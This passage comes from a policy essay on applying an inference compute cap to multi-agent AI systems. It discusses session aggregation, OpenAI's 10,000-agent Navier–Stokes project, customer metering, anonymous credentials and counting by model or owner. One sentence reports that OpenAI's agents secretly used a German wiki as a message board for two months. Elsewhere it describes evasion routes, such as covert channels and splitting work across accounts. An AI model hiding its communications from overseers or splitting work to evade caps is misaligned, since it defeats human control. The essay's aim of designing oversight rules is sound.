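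Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that many reported benefits of teams come from extra computing. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% correctly on average, and the best type of team answered 38.0%. When team members answered separately and a model chose among their answers, the team got about 31%. Each member had only a share of the 500 tokens, and the model had no reliable way to score the answers, so this is a poor setting for best-of-N.

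Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in view, and M the messages that team members pass on from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much information one thing provides about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes. The inequality favors a single agent that makes perfect use of everything in view. Real models often lose track of details in long texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when that happens.

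These studies mostly compare a team with one agent given the same total compute. For an inference cap, it matters more whether a customer can get around a per-session limit by opening more sessions. Even if a team only matches one very large session, the customer can split the work and avoid the limit without losing performance. Splitting is a poor way to evade a cap only on tasks like the planning game, where teams do much worse. It would work on many other tasks, including software and mathematics, where scoring is often automatic.

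A regulator would also need to decide how to measure a team's compute. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote. If every team member reads the same long instructions, most of the tokens in a total count are repeats, so some researchers count only the tokens used for thinking. A cap in FLOP/s should include the compute that chips use to process input, but not text that the provider reuses from a cache.

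### How far OpenAI's 10,000 agents communicated

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest documented case of pooled work. OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start under a smooth outside force. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and succeeded about 88 hours after the effort began.

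Agents could send messages within their own group. OpenAI's staff also passed ideas between groups. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights and put them into new prompts, and the successful group worked from such prompts. Staff had also given agents the solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 other agents had solved in about 50 hours. Under Aguirre's definition, the graph would probably continue through the Codex summaries, because an AI system consolidated the ideas even though people directed the process.

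The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. They averaged one message for every 48,000 tokens, and 8.5 messages per second overall. An ordinary laptop could forward messages at that rate, so a customer could coordinate a similar project from outside the service even if its sessions were perfectly isolated. If the 10,000 agents sent all the messages, each sent one about every 20 minutes on average. In that time, a covert channel of 1 bit per second could carry a message of about 24 words.

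Combining results from so many sessions would not be difficult either. According to *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a session that can read W tokens can combine at most W/m messages of m tokens each. A session that can read 200,000 tokens can therefore combine 100 results of 2,000 tokens each. To combine 10,000 results, an orchestrator could use 100 sessions to summarize 100 results each and one more to combine the summaries. Writing and reading these 10,100 messages would take about 40 million tokens, or 0.03% of 130 billion.

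The project shows that 10,000 communicating agents can solve a famous problem. OpenAI did not report a trial with 10,000 separate agents, so the project does not show how much the communication helped. Pooling ideas probably helped somewhat, since the successful group built on other groups' ideas.

Adding up all the sessions might not have put the project over Aguirre's cap. The agents wrote about 410,000 tokens per second on average. OpenAI did not give the model's size, but if it used 70 billion weights for each token, this would take 5.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, well below even the reporting threshold. If it used a trillion weights for each token and the agents read 57 uncached tokens for each one they wrote, the rate would be about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly half the cap. Measuring the capacity of the chips instead could give a higher figure. Still, a regulator who wanted to control projects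 like this one might need a lower cap as well as a rule for counting sessions together.

### Adding up each customer's sessions

A natural reply to the objection is to add a per-customer condition. Sessions would count separately only if they were isolated from each other, were run by or for different customers, and worked on different tasks. In the software example, the provider would add up the compute from all 400,000 sessions without needing to know how the results were combined. The condition would also cover best-of-N, which leaves no trace of communication between sessions.

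The word "for" matters because a customer could pay 100 contractors to run parts of a project from their own accounts. The provider should also count as a customer when its own staff use the model, because otherwise the rule would not cover projects like the Navier–Stokes effort, which took place entirely inside OpenAI.

To apply the condition, a provider would first need to know who its customers are. Ansari reports that major providers already link requests to accounts and can trace them, but says this is not a full identity check. Banks have to do more, such as finding out who really owns a company that opens an account. Egan and Heim, whom Ansari cites, have proposed similar checks for companies that rent out computing for advanced AI development. Ansari notes that such checks are harder for inference because providers receive huge numbers of small requests, many generated by programs.

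Metering should be easier. Providers already report how many tokens each request used, with separate counts for reasoning and cached text. A provider could estimate a customer's compute by multiplying the uncached tokens in each request by twice the number of weights in use, then adding up the results. It would have to do this over short periods, because a monthly total could hide a brief burst of very fast computing.

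The bill for a project on the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort would be hard to miss. OpenAI executives put the effort's cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that, at public prices for GPT-6 Astra, the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million, and the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

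Relays would have to pass on a code for each customer, as described earlier. Sun and colleagues explain that relays identify each customer and meter usage for billing, so they already have much of the information. The regulator would also need a way to match codes across providers, or a customer could use five providers and stay below the cap at each.

### Many accounts, shared websites and large businesses

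Someone trying to evade a per-customer total could open many accounts under different names, which Ansari lists among the threats to rules on inference. Ordinary usage limits make this harder. According to Ansari, the highest of Anthropic's standard tiers allows up to 10 million input tokens per minute. Reading that many tokens with a 70-billion-weight model takes about 2.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so an evader would need about 43 accounts at that limit to reach Aguirre's reporting threshold and about 4,300 to reach the cap.

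Providers could look for accounts that share a payment method or become active at the same times. Similar prompts are weaker evidence of coordination. Sun and colleagues collected 17 sets of public instructions from popular coding agents, and each began with at least 1,559 fixed tokens. Thousands of strangers using the same coding agent therefore send requests with identical openings. Copies of a model can also behave alike without communicating, so a provider that relied on similarity would combine many unrelated customers.

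Sessions run by different customers could also exchange results through a shared document or a public website. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reported a similar case that no customer had planned, in which OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German wiki as a message board for about two months. A per-customer condition would have counted those agents together because one company ran them, but it would miss agents from different companies that communicated through the same site.

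Aguirre's graph covers such meetings but also far too much else. If a session reads an AI-written web page that nobody has significantly edited, the computation that produced the page enters the session's graph. With so much AI-written text online, a literal rule would link most sessions that search the web. The law could instead limit aggregation to sessions whose operators intended them to share results, or knew they were sharing results and let it continue. That would leave some accidental cooperation uncounted, but it would spare people whose sessions merely read the same page.

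The condition could also treat ordinary businesses unfairly. Suppose a retailer's app lets shoppers talk to a chatbot through the retailer's account, and 500,000 people are using it at once. At the average rate, their sessions together use 1.25 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is over the cap, even though the shoppers are strangers to one another. The law could treat the retailer as a relay and count each shopper separately, as long as the retailer keeps their sessions apart.

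That becomes harder if the retailer also uses an AI system to read all the conversations each night and order new stock. The system's output depends on every conversation, so Aguirre's graph includes them all. But the shoppers' questions are not part of a fast joint effort to plan stock orders. The law could count sessions together only if they contribute to a common result within a short period, such as an hour. Someone could evade this rule by spreading a project out over time, but that would slow it down, which is the purpose of the cap.

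A business with several large projects could ask to have them counted separately. The provider can't verify that the projects are separate, because the programs that combine results are on the customer's computers. The customer would have to declare its projects, keep records of how results move between them, and let the regulator inspect those records. This would be too much work for a small firm, so it would be reasonable to require it only of customers whose combined sessions pass the reporting threshold.

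### Anonymous users and coordinated sessions

The per-customer condition conflicts with anonymous credentials like the ones Apple uses, because a provider can't add up sessions it can't link to each other. Better security doesn't resolve this conflict.

Applying the condition requires only a record of which customer used how much compute and when, so no one has to read conversations. That record is still sensitive, since it can show when a person is awake or when a company has started a major project. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does. Protected hardware could keep the running totals and alert the regulator only when a customer passed a threshold, but it would still have to link that customer's requests internally.

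Another approach is for the issuer to check that each person is real and give them a fixed number of single-use credentials per day, each good for a set amount of compute. The provider would never see a person's total compute use, but the issuer would know the most they could use.

Suppose each person gets 1,000 credentials a day, and each credential covers one average reply in the hypothetical service. Running at the cap for one hour takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is the full daily allowance of 144,000 people. A smaller group could save up credentials over several days unless they expired quickly. People could also sell the ones they didn't need, and a provider that can't link requests would find this market hard to detect. Limiting credentials would make large anonymous projects difficult to organize, but not impossible.

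Customers who need more than this allowance would have to identify themselves. This seems a fair compromise, because private individuals rarely need thousands of sessions, and companies that need them usually have a contract and an invoice already. It would be hardest on the few people with a good reason for both secrecy and heavy use, such as journalists searching a very large set of leaked documents.

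### Counting by model or by owner

A regulator could avoid questions about customers and tasks by adding up all the sessions that use the same weights. This would fit existing law because, as Ansari observes, current rules regulate the trained model. It requires no identity checks, so people could still use the service anonymously. An orchestrator couldn't escape aggregation by opening more accounts, because the total would already include every session on the model.

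But this rule would put the hypothetical service at five times the cap even if all its users were strangers. Raising the cap to 10^21 FLOP/s would make the service legal, but a single project could then use all 2 million sessions at once. The rule also works badly for models that anyone can download, because thousands of companies may run the same model independently and none of them can know the total. If the law counted only each company's own copies, a team could combine copies at several companies. A developer could also make slightly different versions of a model, so the law would need to define how different two sets of weights must be to count as separate models.

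Counting by common control would mean adding up everything that one company and its subsidiaries operate. This is simpler than examining tasks, because regulators can use ownership records. It would also cover projects that combine several different models and a provider's own research. However, if the rule is applied to the provider, it again includes every user of the service. If it is applied to the customer, it is close to the per-customer condition but would never let a company count unrelated projects separately. It would also miss independent companies working together. Common control may be most useful as a default, if customers can show that some of their work is separate.

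### The case for leaving chat services alone

One could also keep the isolation exemption without a per-customer condition, because a cap is not meant to prevent large numbers of people from chatting. A person typing questions can use only a few sessions at once and usually reads each answer before asking the next. Identity checks on hundreds of millions of people would be costly and intrusive, and would probably catch very few large projects.

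The liability rules in *Keep the Future Human* come closest to this position. They provide safe harbors for AI that is weak, narrow or "passive", meaning it has very limited ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement. Aguirre proposes these safe harbors only for liability, not as exceptions to the cap. But they show that he is concerned about AI that is capable, general and able to act by itself, and much everyday chat involves little independent action.

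This is a good argument for exempting light users from identity checks, but not for exempting a whole service. The same company often offers a chatbot and an API, and a customer's program can use the API to run thousands of agents with nobody reading the replies. Some relays also let programs send requests through consumer subscriptions. The exemption should therefore depend on how much an account uses, not on whether the provider calls the product a chatbot.

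For example, the law could exempt accounts that stay below 10^15 FLOP/s, enough for four average sessions at once, from identity checks. An evader would then need 1,000 such accounts to reach the reporting threshold and 100,000 to reach the cap. Reasoning models could make this allowance too small for some individuals. The regulator could average each account's use over an hour, so a person could occasionally ask a demanding question without showing identification.
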